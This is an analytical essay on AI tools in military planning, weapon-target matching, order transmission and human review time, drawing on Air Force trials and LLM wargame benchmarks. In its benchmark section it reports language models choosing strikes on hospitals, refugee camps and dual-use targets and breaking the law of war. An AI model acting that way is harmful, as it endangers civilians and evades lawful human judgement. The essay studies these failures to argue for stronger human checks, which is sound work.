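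The success rate deserves the same attention, because the 0.09 figure for A assumes that the second interceptor's chances don't depend on what happened to the first. If A carries a countermeasure that defeats both, the second interceptor adds nothing, and the expected loss of the recommended plan doubles to 4.2.

Real problems are far larger. Twenty interceptors of different types and ten missiles allow 10^20 allocations, so programs use mathematical shortcuts and sometimes return a good answer instead of the best one. Similar methods can help assign aircraft to missions in the daily air tasking cycle. No person can recompute the results of problems this large, so a human check depends even more on the inputs and the switching points.

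### Drafting plans with language models

A planner gives a language model the order from higher headquarters, intelligence reports, a list of available forces and an instruction, such as to propose three courses of action. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, calculating at each step which continuations are probable given all the text so far. Many recent models first write out intermediate reasoning by the same method. They can also pass part of the problem to an optimiser or a simulation if somebody has connected one. Otherwise, no step in the process works through the possible plans as the interceptor program did. The commander receives ordinary staff prose describing a few named options, with the forces, phases and risks of each.

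COA-GPT, an early research system, takes mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the Pentagon's Thunderforge project as a prototype by Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril that drafts operational plans and orders and tests courses of action in automated wargames, initially for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

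The best recent evidence on this kind of work concerns mission analysis, the step before options are generated. In this step, a staff reads everything it has and defines the problem by working out what it must do, what it may not do, and which facts are firm and which are assumptions. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory staff documents. Another model graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts. In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while separately planning for regime change, and a good brief had to point out the tension between the two efforts and keep them separate.

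The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58% for points stated outright in one document and 33% for judgements the models had to infer. The models did worst at naming the information the commander would still need (31%) and the decisions that lay ahead (38%). At least 60% of the failures were omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. A separate set of requirements covered specific mistakes, such as treating a moderately confident attribution as confirmed, and a typical brief contained about four of them.

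The benchmark has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a tired staff would do better. Scale AI, which employs most of the researchers, also sells planning software to the Pentagon, although that gives it little reason to publish low scores. The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals, because most of the errors are omissions. An officer who checks a brief for false sentences will find few. To notice an omission, the officer has to know what the brief should contain, which usually means having read the documents.

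### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has run the most detailed public trials of such tools, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get two weeks to build a tool for one small part of air battle management. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then work through simulated combat with and without it. After the first sprint, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that the tools had made decision-making seven times faster without adding mistakes.

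The second sprint, in July 2025, concerned matching weapons to targets. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on a visit to the event, reports that when a tasking order arrived, the software gave operators a ranked list of the available weapons, often with reasons for the ranking. Matching is difficult because a strike may need two aircraft carrying different weapons, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them.

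The tools were fast. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that people needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software generated ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put this at 400 times as many options per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said recommendations came sixteen times faster, presumably using a different measure. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour.

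Some of the quickly generated options were unusable. Claude said they "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for cloudy weather. Such an error is easy to miss because the weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it and the target is within range. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people overall. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

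That last detail matters because many options offer less safety when they share a defect. If each option had an independent 30% chance of being invalid, a commander with ten of them could be almost certain that several would work. But if one correction can fix a fifth or more of a tool's output, one defect must have made all those options invalid. A program that ignores cloud, for example, will repeatedly propose infrared weapons. People could not have filtered the results by hand either, because checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours. In practice they look at the top of the list, so the ranking determines which options they check.

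For the third sprint, in September 2025, Canadian and British operators joined the Americans, and seven teams built tools that drafted complete courses of action. One of the problems was protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship (Breaking Defense, 2026). The most impressive result of the series comes from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which reports that the software produced options in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

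These figures favour the software, but they compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Henley does not give the other tools' scores, the number of options assessed or the criteria for calling an option viable. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the tools two months earlier. Organisers instead introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical operator, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests people still had to work on them.

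In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions in a larger trial called MASH. One tool proposed options for dealing with a target, a second ranked the weapons for each option, and a third added the supporting forces. The three tools could come from different companies. Space Force personnel worked alongside the airmen, and four allied nations observed. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain says the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software. The Air Force has not published what share of the options was usable. It was still analyzing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared in the summer.

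Linking tools makes them harder to check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command network programme, argued in 2025 for keeping each use narrow so that operators would know roughly what result to expect. In a chain of tools, the operator may see only the last result. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the chain would be right about 73% of the time.

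A later sprint, described in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, was probably the most realistic. The problems were ambiguous, and the rules of engagement changed while the operators were working. Henley gives no figures for speed, number of options or viability, so it is unclear whether the 97% would hold under such conditions.

### Testing language models for unlawful choices

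A viable plan can still be illegal. In October 2025 Drinkall published a benchmark that measured how often language models struck civilian targets in a simulated air war. In each 14-turn run, a single model controlled six unnamed countries, and each country picked three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as power stations and railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 runs each, split equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

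Every dual-use and civilian target in the benchmark also has a harm score based on civilian casualties in three comparable historical attacks. The scores range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Average harm score per strike, early and late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 and 37.4 |
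| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 and 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 and 23.3 |

All three models took unlawful actions at least sometimes, and the harm per strike rose as the crisis went on. The results depended much more on the model than on the region. However, with only 30 runs per model, the one statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

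Each run involved 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns, and picking at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes. The models avoided such targets most of the time, but that falls short of a rule that allows no deliberate exceptions. Drinkall acknowledges that the study has no human baseline and that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models were also playing governments, not advising a commander who could refuse. A commander would probably notice a proposal to bomb a hospital. The dual-use strikes, which were at least five times as common, are a bigger problem for human checks because someone must weigh the military gain of each one against the likely harm to civilians.

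The three models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. The nearest substitute is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with legal dilemmas such as human shields and protected sites. The leading closed models largely complied with the law of war, but models small enough to run on a device in the field violated it in nearly 70% of cases. Models committed fewer violations when they wrote out their reasoning, while compressing a model to fit weaker hardware made its decisions much worse.

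This result is consistent with improvement since GPT-4o but does not measure it, because the two benchmarks use different scenarios and scoring. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes a third approach, testing models against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. The closest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, whose scenarios included constraints that a plan must respect. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but four other models covered more of what the experts wanted. The legal risk of a planning tool therefore depends on which model it uses and what hardware it runs on, and a commander cannot tell either from the text of a plan.

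### How a menu shapes the choice

Commanders have long chosen from options that their staff prepared. Ohlund similarly says the software is meant to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) reviewed 388 sources in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* and concluded that the human task is shifting from deliberating to validating what a machine has generated. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also argue that such systems shape the choice before a person starts to make it. Neither work tests its claim in an experiment, but the interceptor example shows how software can shape a choice even when every number is correct.

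The program compared four plans, all of which fire the three interceptors at once. If there is time for a second shot, it is better to fire one at each missile, see what happens, and send the third after whichever dangerous missile is left, with A taking priority. This reduces the expected loss from 2.1 to about 1.5. This plan also loses less if the value entered for B's target is wrong. If the true value is 40, it loses about 7.0 on average, against 12.9 for the program's recommendation. The program did not evaluate this plan because the developer did not include waiting among the possible moves, and a commander who picks the top entry has no reason to think of it.

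Chained tools can lose options in the same way. In MASH, the second tool ranked weapons only for the actions that the first had proposed, and the third worked from the second tool's matches. If the first tool proposes only ways to destroy a radar and leaves out jamming it, no later step will add that option. The first tool may also omit requesting another drone pass or doing nothing for an hour.

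The way a screen presents the options can also affect which one a commander chooses. Wood and colleagues name framing effects as a basic risk of decision support and cite experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the best known, most people chose a certain outcome over a gamble when the results were described as lives saved, but most preferred the gamble when the same results were described as deaths.

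A designer can change a decision more directly by choosing which number to show. Firing two interceptors at A and one at B gives an expected loss of 2.1, which is clearly better than the 3.4 for the reverse. The two plans have the same 64% chance of stopping both missiles, however, so a commander shown only that figure would see no difference between them. Both measures are accurate, but only expected loss depends on what the missiles would hit.

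An explanation shown with the recommendation helps less than one might expect. The interceptor program could add that A threatens the more valuable target and that a second interceptor cuts A's chance of getting through from 30% to 9%. That explanation is clear, relevant and correct given the inputs, but the program would produce the same one if B were heading for the evacuees. A language model also generates its explanation by the same process as the plan, so a fluent account of why an option is best may not describe how the model arrived at it. Explanations can still influence people. DefenseScoop reported that the reasons given with the rankings in the second sprint made battle managers more confident, though testing whether people accept machine advice too readily takes controlled experiments. A reviewer learns more from an explanation that lists the inputs, their dates and the change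 that would reverse the recommendation, because the reviewer can check each of these against information from outside the program.

Supporters of the software reply that human staffs also miss options, and probably miss more of them. A staff at the end of a night shift tends to propose what it did last time. In the third sprint, fewer than half of the human options were viable, even though the operators were not under fire. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that, for a closer look at something, the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft automatically comes to mind, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He sees the purpose of such software as suggesting means that an operator would not have thought of.

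This is a good argument, and the trials support it better than they support the claims about speed. But Mucheberger, speaking only for himself, also said that he lacks the training to make full use of the other services' systems. For such an operator, the unfamiliar option may be both the most useful and the hardest to check. Existing lines of authority offer some protection, though following them uses up some of the time the software saved. As Ohlund notes, an air battle manager is not authorized to order a space or cyber operation, so the proposal has to go to a commander who is, and whose staff are more likely to know what the satellite cannot detect.

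## Passing orders: from approval to the unit that acts

Once a commander with the right authority chooses an option, someone has to tell a unit to carry it out. NATO and the US Army define an order as a written, oral or signalled communication that conveys a superior's instructions to a subordinate (Vestner 2023, *From Strategy to Orders*). The Army's planning manual distinguishes five kinds of combat order. An operation order sets out a whole operation, and a fragmentary order changes part of an earlier one. A warning order tells units to prepare for something that a later order will spell out. The other two kinds cover movement and support services.

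### From approval to acknowledgement

The officer in the corps headquarters has approved a strike on the rocket launcher. The order has to specify the battery that will fire, the target's type and location, the kind and number of rockets, the time, and any restriction, such as an air corridor the rockets must not cross. It also has to state who issued it and how the battery should report back.

Drafting turns the decision into specific details. Formatting puts each detail in the correct field for the receiving computer. Addressing selects the recipients, including the rocket battery and any unit that has to stay clear of the target. The order then travels over a radio or data network, and the battery acknowledges it. An automatic acknowledgement proves only that a computer received the message. A soldier may not have read it yet, and the battery may have no rockets left.

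An amendment changes some details of an order, and a cancellation withdraws the whole order. Both must refer to the original. If the headquarters corrects the launcher's location and the correction arrives as a new order, the battery could fire at both places.

### The artillery link

The Army long did much of this work by hand. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes the process without Maven as slow and prone to error at every stage, from collecting data to matching munitions and granting permission. In the XVIII Airborne Corps's version of Maven, a strike request moves through the chain of command inside the program. Once a person approves it, Maven sends the target data and the fire order straight to the artillery's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), so no one has to retype them.

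A similar arrangement exists below corps level. The Kentucky National Guard reports that its 138th Field Artillery Brigade uses Maven to pass data from the US Air Force's Middle East command to the brigade's fire control element in Jordan. Once staff confirm a target, they can send it to AFATDS to generate a fire mission.

AFATDS, which is decades older than Maven, already automated part of the work. *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes a case in which an intelligence source reports an enemy missile. The software checks the report against a list of high-priority targets and pairs the target with a weapon. It then finds that the Army missile's path would cross an air corridor and shows the operator an amber warning. The operator accepts the mission, which sends a message to the Army's liaison team at the air headquarters.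 A handshake icon appears on that team's display, and a second operator approves or denies the mission. The order goes to the firing unit only after the second operator approves it.

Two people therefore handled the order after the software matched the weapon, and the second knew about air traffic that the first might not have seen. Hughes adds that the system's planners intended it to work without the first operator's step. A later browser version lets users set "intervention points", according to the U.S. Army's *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander*. These are presumably the stages where a mission waits for a person, in which case users can change the number of human checks.

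Designers of a direct link also have to decide which version of the target record it sends. If the launcher moves 300 metres after the officer approves the strike, the order can contain either the approved location, which the launcher has left, or the new one, which nobody has approved. Probasco leaves out Maven's operating details because the system is in use, so it isn't publicly clear which location the battery would receive. A cautious design would send only the approved version and hold the order for a fresh approval if the record had changed by more than a set amount.

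### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Air strikes need far more coordination than artillery fire. The air tasking order assigns all air missions for a 24-hour period. For each mission, it lists the mission number, aircraft type, call signs, target location and time over the target. It also lists the radio frequencies, the agency that controls the flight, the tanker each aircraft will refuel from and how much fuel it will take. The order goes out with special instructions, which explain procedures to aircrew, mostly in prose, and an airspace control order, which sets out corridors, altitudes and restricted areas.

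Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the 72-hour timeline to the Vietnam War and find that it still appears in US doctrine from 2018 and an Air Force manual from 2024. They propose decision support for most of the cycle.

| Stage | Hours before execution | Main product | What the proposed software would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive | Outside the proposal |
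| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list | Replace spreadsheets and slides with one shared set of data |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan | Gather data for choosing weapons, and produce the schedule in minutes |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order and its companion documents | Generate the documents almost at the push of a button |

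Target nomination and the choice of weapons overlap by 12 hours, and the finished order comes out 12 hours before the day it covers. Planners lock the target list at the 36-hour point. Adding a target after that can require taking aircraft from another mission, which changes the escorts, the tankers and the timing of other strikes. People can rarely work through all these consequences in time, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see handling late changes as one of the main uses for the software.

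The largest saving would come in allocation, where planners divide aircraft, crews and weapons among the missions. A 2005 thesis by three Air Force officers implies that this takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect an algorithm to produce the schedule in minutes, followed by review and revision that "might only take a few hours". Producing the orders now takes six hours and would take only as long as people need to review and approve the documents, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't estimate that time. Choosing weapons and planning the details of each mission would still require experienced people.

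Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the solutions they propose do not exist, although some parts may be in development. The Air Force still builds its tasking orders with the Theater Battle Management Core System, introduced in 2000 and 2001. Of the newer tools they found, only KRADOS, a cloud-based replacement still in development, appears to use live data in working air operations centres.

Even if allocation fell from 15 hours to three and order production from six hours to one, the cycle would still take about 55 hours, down from 72. Cutting it to a single day would also require much faster work on targets and weapons. The XVIII Airborne Corps sped up its targeting with Maven, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a similar gain in the air cycle, but they don't estimate its size.

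The proposal would also change how plans are reviewed. A planner who spends hours matching tankers to strike aircraft checks the plan while making it, and may notice that one tanker is assigned to two formations at the same time. With automatic scheduling, checking becomes a separate job for someone who did not build the plan. Human review would also take up most of the remaining allocation time, so a commander who wanted a faster cycle would try to shorten review first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead senior officers to underestimate how many people and how much time a complex judgement needs.

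### Ammunition resupply

Faster artillery uses up ammunition faster, and resupply also depends on orders. At present, units report their stocks and their expected needs for up to the next 72 hours in logistics reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff then check the figures, forecast what the batteries will need, ask what the supply points can provide, draft the ammunition order by hand, and plan the delivery.

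Maven already holds the planned targets, which could be the starting point for an ammunition forecast. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest adding data on stocks, transport units and road conditions. The software could then keep a draft ammunition order up to date for a commander to review and send at any time, and propose a delivery plan within minutes. Like the air tasking software, this is a proposal, but Army organisations are working on digital stock reports and route-planning tools that could feed into it.

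If a draft order keeps changing, a commander who reads it at 10:00 and sends it at 10:20 may send quantities they never saw. To prevent this, the program would have to freeze a numbered version when the review begins and show what has changed since.

Mistakes in resupply are usually easier to reverse than mistakes in a strike. A lorry sent to the wrong battery can turn round, though the right battery may have nothing to fire in the meantime. This makes resupply a sensible place to try automatic orders first. Speed need not reduce checking here, because staff could use the time they save to react faster or to examine more alternatives, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note.

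### Fewer copying errors, fewer chances to object

Manual steps cause errors, for example when people convert coordinates from one format to another. A latitude of 34 degrees 30 minutes is 34.5 degrees in decimal form, and anyone who types it as 34.30 moves the target by a fifth of a degree, or about 22 kilometres. The friendly-fire strike in Afghanistan in 2001, in which a positioning device reset to its own location, also involved two formats. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002), the controller first worked out the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, then recalculated it in decimal degrees shortly before the bomb fell on friendly troops. Software can do such conversions reliably, but a direct link would still have passed on the wrong position if the device had already replaced the target's position with its own.

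Unsynchronised lists are probably the more serious problem. Planners have built the target list for air strikes mostly in spreadsheets and slides, with copies at several headquarters. Classification rules and poor communications often prevent them from working on one copy on a shared drive. If new information shows that a building on the target list is a shelter, and one headquarters moves it to the no-strike list, a planner elsewhere with yesterday's copy can still assign an aircraft to it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name civilian harm and attacks on friendly forces as possible results. A single shared list would largely remove this danger if everyone could access it.

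The same change also makes some errors harder to notice. When two lists disagree, someone has a reason to telephone and check, but a wrong entry in a shared list looks the same to everybody. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe another risk, that people may stop checking because they assume the software "already cross-checks everything".

Some handovers bring in information that the headquarters lacks. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target requires four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two suitable aircraft that can carry two missiles each. The planning software has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use the weapon, so someone has to ask the squadron. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat this call as a delay that better data would eliminate. They are right about the qualifications, but the officer who answers might also mention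 things that a database of qualifications would not include, such as that one pilot has flown three nights in a row or that a crew saw civilians near the target that morning.

Staffing numbers give a rough idea of how many such conversations disappear. Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had used more than 2,000. Most of the people no longer needed probably moved data around and had little chance to stop a bad strike. Nobody knows how many errors they caught or introduced.

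A manual step protects against mistakes only if the person doing it knows something the sender does not and has the authority to stop the order. A clerk who copies coordinates into another program usually has neither, so replacing that step with a direct link removes little protection. The liaison officer in Hughes's example has both, which is a good reason to keep that approval even if it adds a minute.

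The unit that receives an order is the last that can object to it. Vestner warns that soldiers who get instructions through a computer may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI system created the instructions, and wants doctrine to require openness about this. A battery commander who doubts an order needs this information to know whom to ask. An officer who approved the order from a list, rather than writing it, may know little more about the reason for it than the battery does.

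### Calling an order back

A cancellation can cross a network as quickly as the order did. Whether it arrives in time depends on much more than transmission, and a faster order makes the problem harder. Let *d* be the delay between approval and the order's arrival at the battery, *p* the time the battery needs to prepare and fire, and *c* the time a cancellation takes to get from the person who notices a mistake to the crew. Then

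time left to notice the mistake = *d* + *p* − *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that retyping and relaying an order takes four minutes, the battery needs three minutes to fire, and a cancellation by radio takes one. Someone at the headquarters then has six minutes after approval to notice that the supposed launcher is a lorry. A direct link removes almost all of the relay time, which leaves about two minutes. Even if cancellation were also instant, they would have only about three minutes, half the original time. Whatever the figures, each minute saved in relaying the order leaves one minute less in which someone could stop it.

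Cancelling an order is often slower than issuing it because the person who issues it has the authority and a screen built for the job, while the person who discovers a mistake may be an intelligence analyst, a liaison officer or a soldier near the target. That person may first have to find out which order is affected and persuade someone to withdraw it. Software could shorten this search by linking each order to the records behind it, so that when a building is added to the no-strike list, every order that names it comes up immediately. US artillery also has an emergency voice procedure in which anyone who sees a danger can call "check firing" and the guns stop.

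The US military faced this problem long before it had computers. In 1898, during the war with Spain, the dispatch ship *Dolphin* fired in support of Marines on land, and its poorly directed shells drove one Marine platoon from its position. The shelling stopped when Sergeant John Quick signalled to the ship with flags, according to a publication of the U.S. Marine Corps. The people in danger knew about the error first, and stopping the fire depended on whether they could get a message to the ship.

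In an air campaign, a cancellation must reach more recipients. The headquarters may have sent out several versions of the tasking order, because allied countries receive only what the release rules allow. It must also tell the escorts and tankers assigned to the strike. Software that works out the consequences of adding a target should be able to do the same when planners remove one. Once the aircraft are airborne, the controlling agency has to reach the crew on the frequencies listed in the order. After the crew releases a weapon, it is usually too late to cancel the strike.

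According to the U.S. Army, the browser version of AFATDS lets users cancel requests for air support. Public accounts give much more detail about how fast orders go out, but they don't include the time a cancellation takes to reach a crew. An exercise could easily test this by cancelling some missions without warning and recording how many crews found out in time.

Headquarters can also rely less on recalling orders. An order can expire at a set time, or require the crew to get a final confirmation shortly before firing. The strike then does not go ahead if the crew hears nothing further. But an enemy who jams the radio can also prevent lawful and urgent strikes.

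### Mission command and the pull towards headquarters

Fast links also affect who makes the decisions. Under the doctrine of mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition, which calls for centralised intent and decentralised execution. The article objects that even Russian command practice, which it describes as rigid and directive, leaves execution to subordinates. It argues that the doctrine is meaningful only if subordinates also make real decisions.

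*Technology and Command* (McClure, 2000) explains the concern through a short history. Commanders of small armies directed their troops by voice. As armies grew, Frederick the Great scripted battles in advance, but a script could not adapt to surprises. German forces in the First World War set objectives and let lower units decide how to reach them. McClure predicted that the United States would return to direct control, now over great distances, because its shrinking forces would be less flexible and less able to absorb a serious loss. One problem McClure expected was that plentiful information would tempt commanders to supervise tactics instead of working on strategy.

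Faster communications are another reason to expect a return to direct control. By the usual account, Prussian generals developed mission command because nineteenth-century armies had become too fast and too spread out for one person to direct. If commanders delegated because communication was slow, faster communications weaken the case for delegating. According to one American forecast from 1996, the doctrine would "have died with the last non-digital company command".

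The Army still endorses mission command, at least on paper. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, quote the promise in current Army doctrine to empower "subordinate decision making". They concede that senior officers with a detailed live picture can be tempted to supervise every tactical decision. They propose designing the flow of information so that large amounts of data go up and only short, relevant guidance comes down, with AI doing the condensing in both directions.

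Matei and Reed open with a Ukrainian brigade intelligence officer who sees one alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike without reviewing the full video feeds. They present this as initiative at the front, and it may be, but a headquarters that sets the software's filter could formally delegate strikes and still determine most of them by controlling which alerts officers see.

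There is little direct evidence of centralisation. The strongest example in these sources comes from the French Army, which observed that certain centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". This is the army's judgement of its own experience, not a measured effect. Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Maven gives the Army staffs who coordinate artillery direct access to satellite data that they could not easily get before, and the brigade in Jordan receives information from a much higher headquarters. Units with better information can make more decisions themselves, if their superiors let them.

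The air tasking cycle shows more clearly how the balance could shift. The air tasking order sets call signs, routes and times, so it already leaves crews less freedom than a typical mission-type order. But the air operations centre leaves the detailed planning of many strikes to the flying units, which know their own aircraft and crews. The proposed database would give the centre that knowledge too, including each pilot's qualifications. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want both the centre and the units to use the database, and they expect experienced people to keep planning the missions. However, a commander in a hurry could do more of the planning centrally.

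Fast links therefore make centralisation easier but not inevitable. To check for it, an armed force could record which rank approves a given kind of strike before and after it adopts a new system, and how often headquarters overrules a subordinate's plan. Whether command has centralised would matter most when the network fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that forces may become less resilient if they cut too many people and too much time from their decision cycles. A battery that has received every target from higher command for a year will have had little practice in choosing its own when jamming cuts the link.

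## How much time is left for a human check

Whether a command can afford to open the records behind each symbol, and not just glance at the image, depends on how many people it assigns to review, how long they work and how many items they receive:

review time per item = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer / items.

The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that reviewers never eat, attend a briefing or wait for a file to open.

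### Minutes per target in Operation Epic Fury

Harper reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the campaign against Iran. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 6 April, the 38th day, also gives a total of more than 13,000. That is about 342 targets a day. If 20 people, the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell, each worked a 12-hour shift every day, they would together have 14,400 minutes a day, or about 42 person-minutes per target if they did nothing else.

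But the pace was uneven. General Caine counted more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). An earlier CENTCOM fact sheet gives a total of about 6,000 for the first 13 days.

| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day | Minutes each with 20 reviewers | Minutes each with 100 reviewers |
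|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 72 |
| First 13 days | about 6,000 | 462 | 31 | 156 |
| Days 14 to 38 | about 7,000 | 280 | 51 | 257 |
| All 38 days | more than 13,000 | 342 | 42 | 210 |

The Pentagon has not published how many people checked these targets, so both staffing levels are assumptions. Several headquarters probably shared the work, which would put the true number well above 20.

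Planners had also prepared many of the targets long before the war. Caine said they had planned against this set of targets for months, and in some cases years, and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned ones. If 20 people had reviewed the 1,000 opening-day targets over the preceding 30 days, they would have had more than seven hours for each. But a file that was correct in January may be out of date by the end of February. Someone has to confirm each building's use again shortly before the strike, and the 14-minute figure applies to that check.

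If an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander must each look at every target, 42 minutes of staff time per target gives each of them only 14 minutes. The scarcest specialists have the least time. Two legal advisers who had to see every target would have had about four minutes per target on an average day and less than a minute and a half on the first day.

Reviewers also spend time on candidates that never become strikes. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the invasion of Iraq, records that commands nominated 30,542 aim points (the exact spots a weapon should hit) and that 25,240 reached the approved target list. If the ratio were the same in Iran, 42 minutes per target would fall to 35 minutes per candidate.

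Even 35 minutes is far longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli personnel reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 342 targets in under two hours, so the number of targets can't by itself explain checks that short. The length of a check also depends on how many reviewers a command provides and what it requires them to open.

Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go even faster, with firing units making 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a 20-person cell divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Giving every decision ten minutes of one person's time would take 167 people.

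### When the data work gets faster

In a hypothetical 12-hour targeting process, staff spend ten hours gathering and matching data and two reviewing the result. New software then does the data work 100 times faster.

| Change | Data work | Review | Total | Review as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours | 17% |
| Data work 100 times faster | 6 minutes | 2 hours | 2.1 hours | 95% |
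| Data work takes no time at all | 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 100% |
| Data work 100 times faster, review halved | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 91% |

The data work is now 100 times as fast, but the whole process is less than six times as fast. The part that nobody has sped up limits the overall gain, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Better software can save at most six more minutes, while halving the review would save an hour. If a general then asks for the process to take half the time, the staff can do it only by shortening the review, even if nobody wants weaker checks.

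The real proportions may be even more lopsided. If Cukor was right that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data, the same hundredfold gain in collection speed would cut 100 hours of work to about four, three of them spent on analysis. CSIS quotes Stanley describing how people moved detections by hand from one system to the next, which is consistent with such a split.

Public statements about speed seldom separate the stages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI can turn "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Both claims can be true, but if the machine's work takes seconds, the human decision accounts for nearly all the remaining time, and anyone looking for delays will find them there. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*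 goes further, describing a cut from days to minutes in the entire process from identifying a target to attacking it, which means the human review has to fit into those minutes too.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who quote Cooper's statement, write that AI does not speed up every step equally. They add that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the force also changes who decides, who validates and how people oversee the work. A command could follow that advice by training more reviewers or by removing approvals.

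### Queues in front of a reviewer

In practice, targets arrive in bursts, although the averages above were calculated as if they arrived evenly. A drone might find six vehicles in one valley, then nothing for an hour. Targets that arrive while a reviewer is busy have to wait.

Take one reviewer who needs ten minutes per target on average. In the simplest model of a queue, with targets arriving at random and some checks taking much longer than others,

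average wait = average check time × load / (1 − load),

where load is the share of the reviewer's time that the arriving targets would fill.

| Targets per hour | Load | Average wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 5.7 | 95% | over 3 hours |
| 5.94 | 99% | 16.5 hours |

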